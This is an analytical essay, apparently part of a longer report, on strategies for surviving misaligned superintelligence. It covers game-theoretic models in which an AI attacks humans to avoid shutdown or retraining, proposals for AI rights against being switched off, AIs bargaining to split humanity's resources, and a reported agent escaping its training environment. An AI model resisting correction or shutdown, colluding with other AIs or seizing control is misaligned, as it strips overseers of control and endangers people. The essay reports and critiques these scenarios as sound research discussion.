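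πR² / 4πD² = (R / 2D)² ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰.

Yudkowsky compares this share to $77 out of a $170 billion fortune. He argues that a billionaire won't give a stranger $77 just because he would hardly miss it, and that an AI collecting the Sun's light would likewise need a reason to let some of it reach Earth.

This defeats the idea that an indifferent AI would spare people because doing so would take so few resources, but not Christiano's argument, in which the AI spares them because it cares about them slightly. The comparison also makes sparing people look less likely than it is. A billionaire who gave $77 to everyone who might ask would need more than $600 billion, while an AI would have only one Earth to spare. If it cared enough to give people a billionth of the Sun's output, they would have about twice as much light as Earth receives now.

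### Slight care for the wrong thing

In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* (If Anyone Builds It), Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI could care slightly about people without doing them any good. An AI that held all human values at a low priority might leave people a small but pleasant corner of the universe, but one that held only a few human-like values would be much less predictable, because its other preferences would distort those values. Just as people who want to conserve nature might still remove the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that cause agony, an AI that wanted to conserve humanity might alter people to suit its other preferences.

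Even an AI that wanted free people to get what they want could interpret that goal in many ways. It might grant every wish, including somebody's wish for the end of humanity. It might count all animals as people and build a paradise for nematodes, the tiny worms that outnumber every other animal. Or it might copy everyone's mind into a computer and then not intervene, letting the first people to master the system rule as dictators for as long as the stars lasted. Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions. They doubt that an AI would pick up such a preference at all, because they suspect that caring a little about almost anything is a human quirk.

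Many of their examples concern whether the future would be good, while Christiano's estimate concerns whether billions of people would die. Both sides could be right, since an AI might keep people alive in a world they hated. The examples also raise more concern about an AI that tries to help people than about one that merely holds back from harming them. An AI would need a theory of what people want in order to grant their wishes, but it wouldn't need one to leave Earth its sunlight and a stable climate. Even an AI that otherwise left people alone would limit their freedom, because it would have to stop them from building a rival superintelligence.

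Soares believes that making an AI care even slightly about people, in a way that survives the AI's reflection on its own values, is almost as hard as the whole alignment problem. That may be true of instilling care deliberately, but training might leave some behind by chance. Even someone who thinks no method can produce safe values can hope for this. The same process could also leave behind a slight dislike of people, which would matter just as much when sparing them takes so few resources.

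### Turning a fight into trade

An AI that doesn't care about people may still keep a bargain if it would lose more by breaking it. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), law professor Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein propose to make such bargains possible by letting AIs sign contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, though they aren't human either. Salib and Goldstein base their case on game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

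Under present law, an AI belongs to the company that made it. If only 40 percent of its goals overlap with the company's, the company gains by replacing it with a version whose goals overlap by 80 percent. The AI therefore has reason to resist, which gives people reason to strike first. Salib and Goldstein call any attempt to disable the other side for good an attack, and this includes shutting the AI down or retraining it. They assign these illustrative payoffs:

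| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

Whatever people do, the AI does better by attacking. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if people attack, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if they don't. The same is true for people, so both sides attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have got 3,000 each by leaving each other alone. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't help, because it already expects people to switch it off.

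A law against deleting AIs might not help either. People could still make the AI work for them but would have to treat it better, so the AI might get 1,500 by obeying and people 3,500. Both would prefer this to a fight. But the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey, and people need more than 3,000 or they would do better to leave it alone. Together they need more than 4,000, so if a one-sided attack were worth only 3,999, there would not be enough for both. The AI would also have reason to distrust the law, since everything it gains from it comes at people's expense.

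Humans and AIs can both get richer by trading under small contracts. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could make either side compensate the other for breaking the deal. A contract never to destroy each other would be of little use, because after a breach there would be no court left to enforce it. Salib and Goldstein value each small exchange at 3 units per side, so after 1,667 exchanges each side has gained more than 5,000 units, the most it could have won by attacking.

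This calculation values a gain in the distant future the same as a gain today. Salib and Goldstein say that discounting the future would generally just increase the number of exchanges needed, but that is true only if both sides are very patient. At a discount rate of d per exchange, endless trade is worth about 3/d, which exceeds the 5,000 from a successful attack only if d is below 0.06 percent. At 0.1 percent, endless trade is worth 3,000, so no number of exchanges would be enough. A small chance in each round that the other side will attack has the same effect as discounting. The model also treats the spoils of an attack as a fixed sum, although land and energy that an AI seized would keep producing.

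War is a stable outcome of the new game even when the players are patient. If the AI expects people to attack, it gets 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by offering to trade. Rights therefore make peace possible, but both sides also have to expect it. Salib and Goldstein think the law can help because it gives millions of people a shared idea of how everyone else will behave.

They also cite evidence that trade discourages violence. Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims have long traded with each other have less conflict between the two groups today. In a randomized trial, Israelis given the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. A 1999 review found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as studies reporting the opposite. However, neither side in any of these cases could hope to replace the other with machines.

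### When the AI no longer needs the deal

Salib and Goldstein's argument applies to AIs of moderate power, meaning roughly human-level systems, including some well below or above that level. People can switch off an AI weaker than these, while one that could reliably overpower humanity might need nothing from people and risk nothing by attacking them.

The bargain weakens gradually between these extremes. As an AI grows stronger, it can expect to gain more from attacking and lose less in the fight, while people have less to sell. Suppose victory became worth 50,000 and each exchange only 0.3. Peace would then need more than 166,000 exchanges to pay off, instead of 1,667, and the AI would choose it only if its discount rate were below 0.0006 percent per exchange.

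The bargain could end even sooner if both sides expect it to end. Salib and Goldstein's peaceful outcome requires repeated exchanges with no known end. If both sides could foresee the day when the AI would no longer need people, the AI would have reason to attack on that day, and people would have reason to attack earlier, while they still could. Salib and Goldstein call such a situation a Thucydides Trap, after a common explanation of the war between Athens and Sparta. They believe trade avoids the trap because both sides gain from it, but it can only do that while both expect those gains to continue.

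Their long-run hope rests on comparative advantage, but they say much depends on which resource the AI is short of. An AI short of chips might pay people to maintain its computers, because people can live without chips. An AI short of energy would do better to take the power stations and let people starve. A footnote mentions a possible deterrent, a system that would automatically destroy resources the AI wanted if it took over. This could make an attack less worthwhile, but only if the AI could not disable the system first.

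Christiano's comment describes a bargain that might still work when the AI no longer fears people. If some civilizations, here or elsewhere, keep control of their AIs, they could run simulations of AIs that wrongly believe they have defeated their makers, and reward those that treat their makers kindly. An AI that had just taken over could not rule out being in such a simulation. If sparing people used up a billionth of a universe, even a one in a million chance of gaining a thousandth of a universe would make up for it.

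Soares finds such reasons for hope implausible, and another commenter compares them to a Hail Mary, a desperate long pass in American football. An AI that can imagine testers who reward mercy can also imagine testers who reward something else, such as efficiency. The argument works only if tests that reward mercy are more likely than tests that reward ruthlessness. People's own wish to survive is some reason to think so, but nobody knows how to estimate the difference in likelihood.

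### Obligations and symbiosis

Other writers want to give AIs more than commercial rights. *Against Coercion* (2026) proposes a "Synthetic Social Contract" that would make AIs legal persons. An AI would own its weights (the learned numbers that define it) and the computing resources it needs to exist, and this right would be as inalienable as a person's right to bodily integrity. The paper argues that a superintelligence would stay loyal to the contract out of self-interest, partly because the contract would protect AIs from each other as well as from people.

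An inalienable right to stay in existence would make a dangerous AI harder to shut down. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) looks for a compromise in due process and in balancing an AI's rights against those of others. Such a procedure could matter a great deal while people can still control the AI, but after that a court order to switch it off would have no effect unless the AI was willing to obey or something stronger forced it to.

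Degroot argues on moral grounds that alignment should help machines understand what they are, rather than enslave them. He sees disturbing echoes of imperialism and colonialism in the exploitation of increasingly capable machines, and asks what responsibilities people have to their "potential synthetic descendants". He thinks this kind of alignment could give people a bright future alongside more capable minds.

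If AIs can suffer or have interests of their own, people may owe them decent treatment whether or not it makes anyone safer. But treating them decently would not by itself protect people, because a misaligned AI might understand that people had been kind to it and see no reason to return the favor. Good treatment could still help while the AI is deciding whether to cooperate, by making it less likely to expect an attack. In Salib and Goldstein's game, that expectation determines whether the two sides trade or go to war.

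Supporters of symbiosis between people and AI sometimes worry about a different danger, that an obedient AI would give enormous power to whoever gave it orders. They would prefer an AI independent enough to resist would-be dictators, as a constitutional court can resist a government. Such an AI would be misaligned with its operators, but it would have to respect human rights and protect democratic institutions. It would therefore be aligned in the broader sense, and developers would face all the usual difficulties in building it.

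### AIs that check one another

If no single AI can be trustworthy, several different ones might keep each other in order. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Hector Zenil's group, proposes this based on a claim that misalignment is mathematically inevitable. The group wants developers to build AIs with deliberately different aims, such as maximizing good outcomes, following rules, seeking truth or looking for novelty. They call this artificial neurodivergence and compare it to an ecosystem, where diversity keeps any one species from taking over.

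Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues explain the proof in words in their 2025 preprint, *Neurodivergent Influenceability as a Contingent Solution to the AI Alignment Problem*. The proof works like the one about the harm-checker, except that the agent's answers settle if the program it simulates halts and never settle if the program runs forever. So no method can determine for every agent whether its answers will settle.

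Like the other undecidability results, this one leaves open what people can prove about an agent they designed themselves. It also concerns whether an AI's behavior is stable, which doesn't determine whether the AI is safe, since a stable AI could have settled on killing everyone and a harmless storyteller might never repeat itself. So the proof does not show that misalignment is inevitable. If it did rule out all reliable prediction, nobody could count on rival AIs to stay in balance either.

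The preprint also argues that if the AIs have unrelated goals, the chance that all of them turn harmful at once shrinks exponentially as their number grows. With five independent AIs that each have a 10 percent chance of turning harmful, that chance is one in 100,000. But the chance that at least one of them turns harmful is 41 percent, and it rises with every AI that developers add. Which figure matters depends on whether the other AIs can stop the harmful one in time. For example, if a single AI could release an engineered plague, the other four might not be able to protect anyone from it.

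To test the idea, the researchers had language models debate ten ethical questions. One asked for the most effective way to stop the exploitation of nature, even if it required radical changes to human civilization. The models took turns, and each debate ended after 50 comments, three repetitions in a row or 45 minutes. In one set of debates, a human expert tried to provoke models that the researchers classed as proprietary, such as ChatGPT. In the other, two openly available models, Mistral-OpenOrca and TinyLlama, tried to provoke other open models. The two sets produced 1,029 comments in total.

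Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues used a stability index to measure how firmly each model held its opinion. The index weighted a comment's meaning at 0.4 and its complexity and emotional tone at 0.3 each. The proprietary models rarely changed their opinions, while the open models often did, mostly under the influence of the provocateurs. The open models' comments fell into more than 12 groups by meaning, compared with at most five for the proprietary models. The researchers conclude that the open models formed a more resilient ecosystem.

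The results do not support that conclusion. The experiment measured variety of opinion, not whether any AI prevented another from doing harm. Some open models came to accept or tolerate the provocateurs' arguments, which included extreme proposals such as letting AI govern to protect nature. That looks more like bad ideas spreading than AIs checking one another. The comparison is also uneven, because the open models faced two AI provocateurs and the others faced one human. Because complexity and tone make up most of the index, a model that restated its view in a shorter, angrier comment could appear to have changed it.

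ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* points out that ten debates don't show whether the idea would work for AIs that run infrastructure or make medical decisions. The models also had nothing to win in the debates, and agreeing with a provocateur in a conversation is very different from risking one's resources to protect people from a stronger AI.

The comparison with nature should worry people too. Ecosystems can stay diverse for millions of years while the species in them come and go, and more than 99 percent of the species that have ever lived are extinct. A balance between AIs could likewise last without including people.

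### Deals without people

Rival AIs might make a deal with each other. Suppose two AIs each control 49 percent of the world's resources and people control the other 2 percent. If the AIs are about to fight, each has reason to want people on its side, since even a small ally could decide the outcome. But the AIs could instead agree not to fight and split people's 2 percent, which people would be too weak to defend. People's support is valuable to the AIs only as long as they can't reach such an agreement.

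AIs may be unusually good at reaching agreements. Programs that can read each other's code can sometimes prove that they will both cooperate. People could not join such a deal, because nobody can inspect a human mind well enough. Salib and Goldstein also note that millions of copies of one AI with the same goals could act as a single player if they could coordinate. A world with many AIs might therefore have far fewer independent rivals than it appears to.

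People might be no safer if the AIs failed to agree. Christiano considers conflict between powerful AIs the most likely reason for humanity to die out after a takeover. Sparing people would take almost none of an AI's resources in the long run, but in a war, an AI that moves a few days faster can win a much larger share of everything. Each side might therefore strip Earth for resources, even if neither wanted people dead.

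*Against Coercion* suggests why AIs might still respect people's rights. If AIs rely on shared rules for protection from each other, an AI that robbed people would give the others reason to fear that they could be next. This might deter AIs that expect to become relatively weak one day from robbing people. However, the rules could protect only AIs. European colonists enforced property rights among themselves while taking land from Native Americans, and their own property law did not collapse as a result.

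Rivalry helps people most if at least one powerful AI cares about them. By Christiano's figures, such an AI could use a tiny part of what it owned to pay the others to spare Earth. If each of five AIs had an independent 50 percent chance of caring slightly, the chance that at least one did would be about 97 percent. But the chances would probably not be independent if the AIs learned from the same human writing by similar methods. An AI that slightly disliked people could also pay the others not to spare Earth. And the caring AI would have to be strong enough to survive until the others were ready to make a deal.

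## Which strategy follows if alignment cannot be counted on

Hoping for mild care, bargains or rivalry makes sense only if somebody is going to build a misaligned superintelligence anyway, which the pessimist's argument assumes in its second step. Without that assumption, the obvious response to an AI that nobody can make safe is not to build it. Elon Musk and the people who want a ban agree that humans could not control a superintelligence, but they recommend opposite things because they disagree about whether anyone can prevent one from being built.

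### The case for not building

Yampolskiy wants developers to build narrow AIs for particular tasks instead of a superintelligence, because nobody can be certain that a superintelligence is safe. The case against building one holds even if we require much less than certainty. If failure would kill all eight billion people alive, a 99.9 percent chance of success still means an expected loss of eight million lives, and nobody has shown that the chance of success is anywhere near that high.

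MIRI wants a worldwide ban on superintelligence, at least until scientists agree that people can build it without destroying themselves. Its case does not depend on alignment being impossible. Bensinger and colleagues expect that people could in principle build AI without its present defects, but they think the field is nowhere near knowing how, and that finding out could take several generations of researchers. MIRI's research leaders put the chance of human extinction above 90 percent if governments don't intervene soon and aggressively. MIRI argues that a ban by the United States and a few allies would not be enough, because a misaligned superintelligence, which its *Briefing on Extinction-Level AI Threats* calls "a global suicide bomb" rather than a national weapon, would be just as deadly whoever built it.

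As a first step, MIRI wants an "off switch", meaning the ability to shut down the most advanced AI projects if governments decide to. To create one, governments would have to:

- identify everyone who could build such an AI
- keep track of the specialized hardware
- confine advanced work to a limited number of monitored sites
- agree in advance on how to order and carry out a shutdown.

Malo Bourgon, MIRI's chief executive, admitted to Canadian members of parliament that the political will to stop is missing. According to the record on openparliament.ca, he wants governments to build the capability now so they have the option later.

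People who doubt that a long ban is wise can still support the off switch. *Comments on MIRI's The Problem* (2025), a post on the blog Bayesian Investor, strongly endorses the off switch but partly disagrees with halting progress for a long time. A commenter on the essay by Bensinger and colleagues objects that their case for a ban relies on AI improving extremely fast. The commenter suggests that researchers might have three years to work with nearly human-level systems, which would give them far more chances to find and correct their mistakes.

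In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Dario Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, calls stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. If alignment were unsolvable, most of this case would fail. A superintelligence would bring few benefits that people could count on, and an authoritarian state that built one would not control it either. Amodei accepts the general point and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that safe AI was impossible.

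Musk's premise is harder to answer in this way, because he assumes that nobody can stop AI's progress, however dangerous it is. This is a prediction about what companies and governments will choose, and people can make it true by believing it. Suppose every company would stop if its rivals did, but each expects the others to continue. Then all of them will continue, even though they would have stopped if they had trusted each other. Many people in the industry share Musk's expectation, but for this reason their agreement is weak evidence that restraint is impossible.

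### Four survival stories

The philosophers Herman Cappelen, Simon Goldstein and John Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories*, sort the ways humanity could come through into four stories:

- **Technical plateau.** The science is too hard, and AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity.
- **Cultural plateau.** Humanity bans the research that would make AI powerful enough.
- **Alignment.** Extremely powerful AIs exist, but their goals keep them from destroying humanity.
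- **Oversight.** Some powerful AIs do want to destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable them.

They look a few thousand years ahead. They count humanity as destroyed if it goes extinct, if its population falls drastically and stays low for thousands of years, or if people lose the ability to make meaningful choices. Their alignment story is broader than adequate safety because it includes an AI that takes over and leaves people in peace. It would also include an AI that kept people because they were useful, so the usefulness strategy is a small part of that story.

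If AI progress hits a technical plateau, people don't have to do anything to avoid destruction. But Cappelen and colleagues point out that AI may not have to be superintelligent to be deadly, since millions of human-level AIs in charge of the economy and weapons might be enough. AI's mathematical results in 2026 also make it hard to believe that progress is about to stop.

A cultural plateau faces three obstacles. People don't agree that AI threatens their existence, companies and governments have a lot to gain from it, and each of them fears that its rivals will continue if it stops. The longer a ban takes to arrive, the more people depend on AI at work and in public services, and the harder it becomes to give up.

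Cappelen and colleagues think an accident could overcome these obstacles if it was large, clearly caused by AI, and hard to blame on a fault that engineers could easily fix. The Hindenburg disaster ended the development of airships, and the accident at Three Mile Island made it much harder to build nuclear reactors, though neither effect has lasted anything like a thousand years. But cars kill more than a million people a year, and nobody has banned them.

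Cappelen and colleagues conclude that some safety work has a hidden downside, because it prevents accidents that might have led to a ban on further AI research. Suppose that in 2030 a safety system stops an AI from destroying a small city. Nobody is hurt, so nobody bans further research, and ten years later a stronger AI gets past the same system and destroys humanity. They suggest preparing to use any accident or near miss to win support for a ban, rather than letting accidents happen. This would keep much of the benefit of a disaster without the loss of a city.

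Oversight has to work for a very long time. People have a 95 percent chance of surviving 3,000 years only if the risk of destruction averages less than about one in 58,000 a year. Every safeguard can also fail, for example because an operator is tired or a shutdown switch doesn't work. The prospects are better if safety keeps improving. If the risk were 0.1 percent a year in the first century and halved every century after, people would have about an 82 percent chance of surviving indefinitely. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that the risk would fall so smoothly. They expect some new abilities to arrive before the safeguards against them, and developers to respond to every gain in safety by building something more powerful.

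They also give four reasons to doubt the alignment story. Companies will train AIs to serve some people at the expense of others. AIs will compete with humanity for resources and control. If an AI turned out to be indifferent to people and left for space, companies would build another they could exploit. And current training methods inspire little confidence.

Rory Svarc, in *Defending Alignment*, replies that these are reasons to expect conflict, but not destruction. Nation states also favor some people over others and fight each other, but nobody would conclude from this alone that they will destroy humanity. That conclusion would need a further argument, for example about nuclear weapons and the people who control them. Similarly, Svarc argues, a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that more power is always better for him. To conclude that AI would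 destroy humanity because power is useful, one has to assume that for a wide range of plausible goals, an AI would do best by seeking power even if this destroyed humanity.

Svarc also finds the evidence about training methods weak. Cappelen and colleagues cite a list of failures as evidence against one method, but half of those failures are older than the method. In another of their examples, an AI had merely learned to ask an unnecessary question before doing a sum.

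Svarc is right that the argument has a gap, but other writers have tried to fill it. Bensinger and colleagues describe an AI whose machinery multiplies so fast that its heat and waste make Earth uninhabitable within months, even though the AI has no wish to harm people. The comparison with nation states is also too reassuring, because states need their citizens and fear each other. Svarc aims only to show that the argument by Cappelen and colleagues doesn't make it unreasonable to give alignment at least a 90 percent chance. Showing this would not justify such a high figure, and neither do the uneven results of training current models.

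### Multiplying the failures

Humanity is destroyed only if all four stories fail. Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimate how likely each story is to succeed if the ones before it have failed, and multiply the chances of failure. Someone who gives every story an even chance gets 0.5⁴, or about 6 percent. They work out several other cases:

| View | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Chance of destruction |
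|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

The strong optimist is nine times as confident in each story as the pessimist, and the pessimist's estimate of the chance of destruction is 6,561 times the optimist's. The preprint mistakenly applies this factor to the chances of survival, which differ only by a factor of about three. Cappelen and colleagues reject the strong optimist's view and think the chance of destruction is at least 5 percent. Even someone who is 80 percent sure of a plateau would need to be more than 75 percent sure of alignment or oversight to get below 5 percent.

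These numbers are illustrations, and the method can make people too optimistic. Each estimate has to assume that the earlier stories have failed, which is easy to forget. If a ban fails because companies are racing, they will probably rush their work on alignment too. Dividing survival into more stories also tends to lower the estimated chance of destruction, since a fifth story with an even chance would halve every result in the table. The table is more useful for seeing how much depends on a single story. If alignment were impossible even in the broad sense, the alignment fan's chance of destruction would double from 21.6 to 43.2 percent, leaving a 56.8 percent chance of survival.

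### Comparing the strategies

A simpler model allows a direct comparison between preventing superintelligence, aligning it and trying to survive it. Let b be the chance that nobody builds one, a the chance that it is aligned if somebody does, and u the chance that people survive a misaligned one. The total chance of survival is

S = b + (1 − b)[a + (1 − a)u].

If b is 0.2, a is 0.3 and u is 0.1, the part in square brackets is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.37, and S is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.37 = 0.496. If alignment is impossible, a is zero and S falls to 0.28, and most of that comes from not building the AI.

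With a at zero, raising b by one percentage point raises the chance of survival by 0.9 points, because in a tenth of the cases where superintelligence is no longer built, people would have survived a misaligned AI anyway. Raising u by one point raises the chance of survival by only 0.8 points, because u makes no difference in the 20 percent of cases where nobody builds a superintelligence. For other values of b and u, a small gain in b is multiplied by 1 − u, and a small gain in u is multiplied by 1 − b.

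The two values are close, so the choice depends mainly on which chance people can change. If b is near zero and nobody can raise it, as Musk's premise implies, survival depends almost entirely on u. Otherwise, trying to be useful is the better strategy only if u is much easier to raise than b. That is doubtful, because usefulness is only one part of u, along with mild care, bargains, rivalry and confinement. If usefulness contributes 2 of u's 10 percentage points, doubling that contribution would raise u to 12 percent and the total chance of survival by 1.6 points. Raising b from 20 to 21.8 percent would have the same effect. Doubling people's usefulness would also be very hard if the AI kept improving faster than they did.

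Alignment research does best if it has a reasonable chance of success. When a is 0.3, raising a by one point adds 0.72 points to the chance of survival, compared with 0.63 for b and 0.56 for u.

The model values all kinds of survival equally, whether people govern themselves or live as pets. If survival under a misaligned AI is instead worth half as much as the other kinds, and a is zero, a gain in b is worth 0.95 of its size and a gain in u only 0.4. The same effort would then have to raise u almost two and a half times as much as b to be equally valuable.

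The three chances also affect one another, though the model treats them as independent. More time could improve alignment. If a delay raised a from 0.3 to 0.5, the chance of survival would rise from 0.496 to 0.64, even if somebody eventually built a superintelligence. But progress on alignment might encourage companies to build one sooner. Making people useful to AIs would probably mean giving AIs a larger role in the economy, which would make them harder to switch off.

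The best argument for an off switch is that people may learn more about a before they have to decide whether to use it. Suppose a is equally likely to be 5 or 55 percent, u is 10 percent, and somebody will build a superintelligence unless governments intervene. The chance of survival is then 37 percent. It would rise to about 58 percent if governments learned the true value of a in time and had a 50 percent chance of stopping development if that value was 5 percent. An off switch would be much less valuable if governments could learn the value only by letting somebody build the superintelligence.

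Finally, the model leaves out the downsides of a ban. Enforcing one could require intrusive surveillance or even lead to war. A ban would also give up the benefits of an aligned superintelligence, which might cure diseases or prevent other catastrophes. But losing those benefits is a weaker objection the less likely alignment is, and it has no force for people who think alignment is impossible.

### Whether an impossibility proof would change behavior

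A proof that alignment is impossible might persuade governments to adopt a ban, since the case for one is strongest if alignment is impossible. *If we had known the atmosphere would ignite*, an online post, makes this argument with an example from the Manhattan Project to build the first atomic bombs. Some of the project's scientists worried that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere, and calculated that it would not. According to the post, if they had found that it would, governments could have secured the world's uranium, watched for enrichment plants and severely punished anyone who built one. If the danger had been real and nobody had done the calculation, the first test in July 1945 would have killed everyone.

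The post proposes a prize of perhaps $10 million for a proof that alignment is impossible. If there is no such proof, nobody has to pay, and the search might still produce ideas that help with alignment. Commenters suggest also paying for a proof that alignment is possible, and the author agrees.

The physicists were studying one kind of explosion, governed by known laws. A proof about alignment would need definitions that nobody has agreed on, and a company could always say the definitions didn't fit its product. One commenter imagines a chief executive telling a senator that one of the proof's assumptions is science fiction and that the company has made sure another doesn't hold.

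In the discussion, the author explains that the prize is for a proof that nobody can guarantee alignment at every level of intelligence, which is much weaker than a proof that no AI can be aligned. Researchers have already proved that no general guarantee exists, and companies have kept building AI. Another commenter doubts that a lack of mathematical certainty would stop anyone who could still say "but I'm 99.9% certain". The proof would not contradict Amodei, who already concedes that people can never reduce the risks to precisely zero.

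The Manhattan Project physicists did not insist on certainty that their work was safe. The novelist Pearl S. Buck reported in 1959 that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the work if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million. No AI developer can show that its risk is that low.

The best reply to the post is that people don't need a proof of impossibility to know they should stop. On this view, an advanced AI is like a chain reaction that will destroy everything unless somebody finds a way to contain it. Nobody should start one until somebody knows how to contain it, and whether an undiscovered method exists hardly matters. The reply overstates how certain the disaster is, but it rightly puts the burden of proof on those who would build the AI. In the model, if the chance of alignment is 5 percent, superintelligence is equally dangerous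 whether the problem is impossible in most cases or just unsolved.

A proof that alignment is impossible would matter more for how long a ban should last. If alignment is only unsolved, a ban gives researchers time and can end when they succeed. If it is impossible in principle, a temporary ban only postpones the disaster, so the ban would have to be permanent to prevent it.

### Restraint in 2026

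Anthropic has begun to slow itself down. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that its CEO, Amodei, called for a slowdown in a September essay and announced in a November essay that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns to predict text. In a passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), Amodei says that the company wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, and that no incident prompted the decision. He calls six weeks very substantial because American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is between about a ninth and a quarter of that lead.

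Its effect on danger is much smaller. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) cites a model from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The model suggests that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, although the group thinks this is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Gaining one year would take nearly 150 such delays at two and a half days each.

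Waiting periods might achieve more. Anthropic will experiment with waiting 14 days before it uses a new frontier model for research on making AI more capable. AI now does a growing share of this research, so holding back each new model slows the work on the next. Lifland estimates that if the leading developers kept to such a rule throughout rapid progress, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. Amodei suggests that the law should require 60 to 90 days at first, which would delay full automation by about two months. Lifland welcomes this but thinks people need many years to make the risk very small. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and try to negotiate a slowdown with China. If China was determined to race regardless, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing.

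Anthropic hopes that its good example will start a "Race to the Top", in which other developers copy its safety practices to attract staff and customers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) objects in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Anthropic is also racing to superintelligence, which encourages its rivals to do the same, and that even its own standards are woefully inadequate.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* presents human control as a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. The company has proposed shared limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. Developers would have to show that they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that the company does not say where the first limit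 should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen if they didn't.

The limits could depend partly on perplexity. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) explains that perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, or token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as someone guessing the roll of an eight-sided die, and a lower score means better prediction. Perplexity is easy to calculate, but a model can become more dangerous without predicting text any better, for example by learning to use tools. Constantin reports that OpenAI also wants the first limit to depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

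In September, according to Constantin, OpenAI also stopped training and testing its strongest models for a time, after an agent had broken out of its training environment. The escape resembles the near misses that Cappelen and colleagues hope might lead to a ban, but it led only to a temporary pause at one company. Together with Anthropic's delay, this pause shows that developers can sometimes pause despite competition, but it is much weaker evidence that all developers would stop for years.

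Legislation could bind companies that would not stop voluntarily. Amodei has sketched an early version of a possible US law. Companies would have to assess the risks of each new frontier model, submit it to outside testing and give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as employees. There would also be a waiting period, which a government agency could lengthen substantially. Lifland quotes Amodei as adding that the government should be able to block a model's release, training or internal use if the risk to the public is unacceptable. Authority over training and internal use is important because a superintelligence might escape or seize power before its release. Lifland supports giving the government this authority but expects its decisions to be disputed, given the current state of the science of risk assessment. Such a law could not bind developers in China.

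The White House has taken a first step towards cooperation with China by moving to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. He wants the United States to seek further coordination on safety while keeping its export controls. Mowshowitz says Amodei supports three bills as ways to restrain China: Match, AI Overwatch and Chip Security. Lifland hopes a pause in American AI research would show China that the United States was serious about a deal.

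A hotline can help two governments respond to an accident, but it does not limit how capable an AI either may build. A shared fear of losing control could become the basis for a treaty that sets such a limit, but each government would need to be able to check the other's chips and data centers before it could safely slow down.
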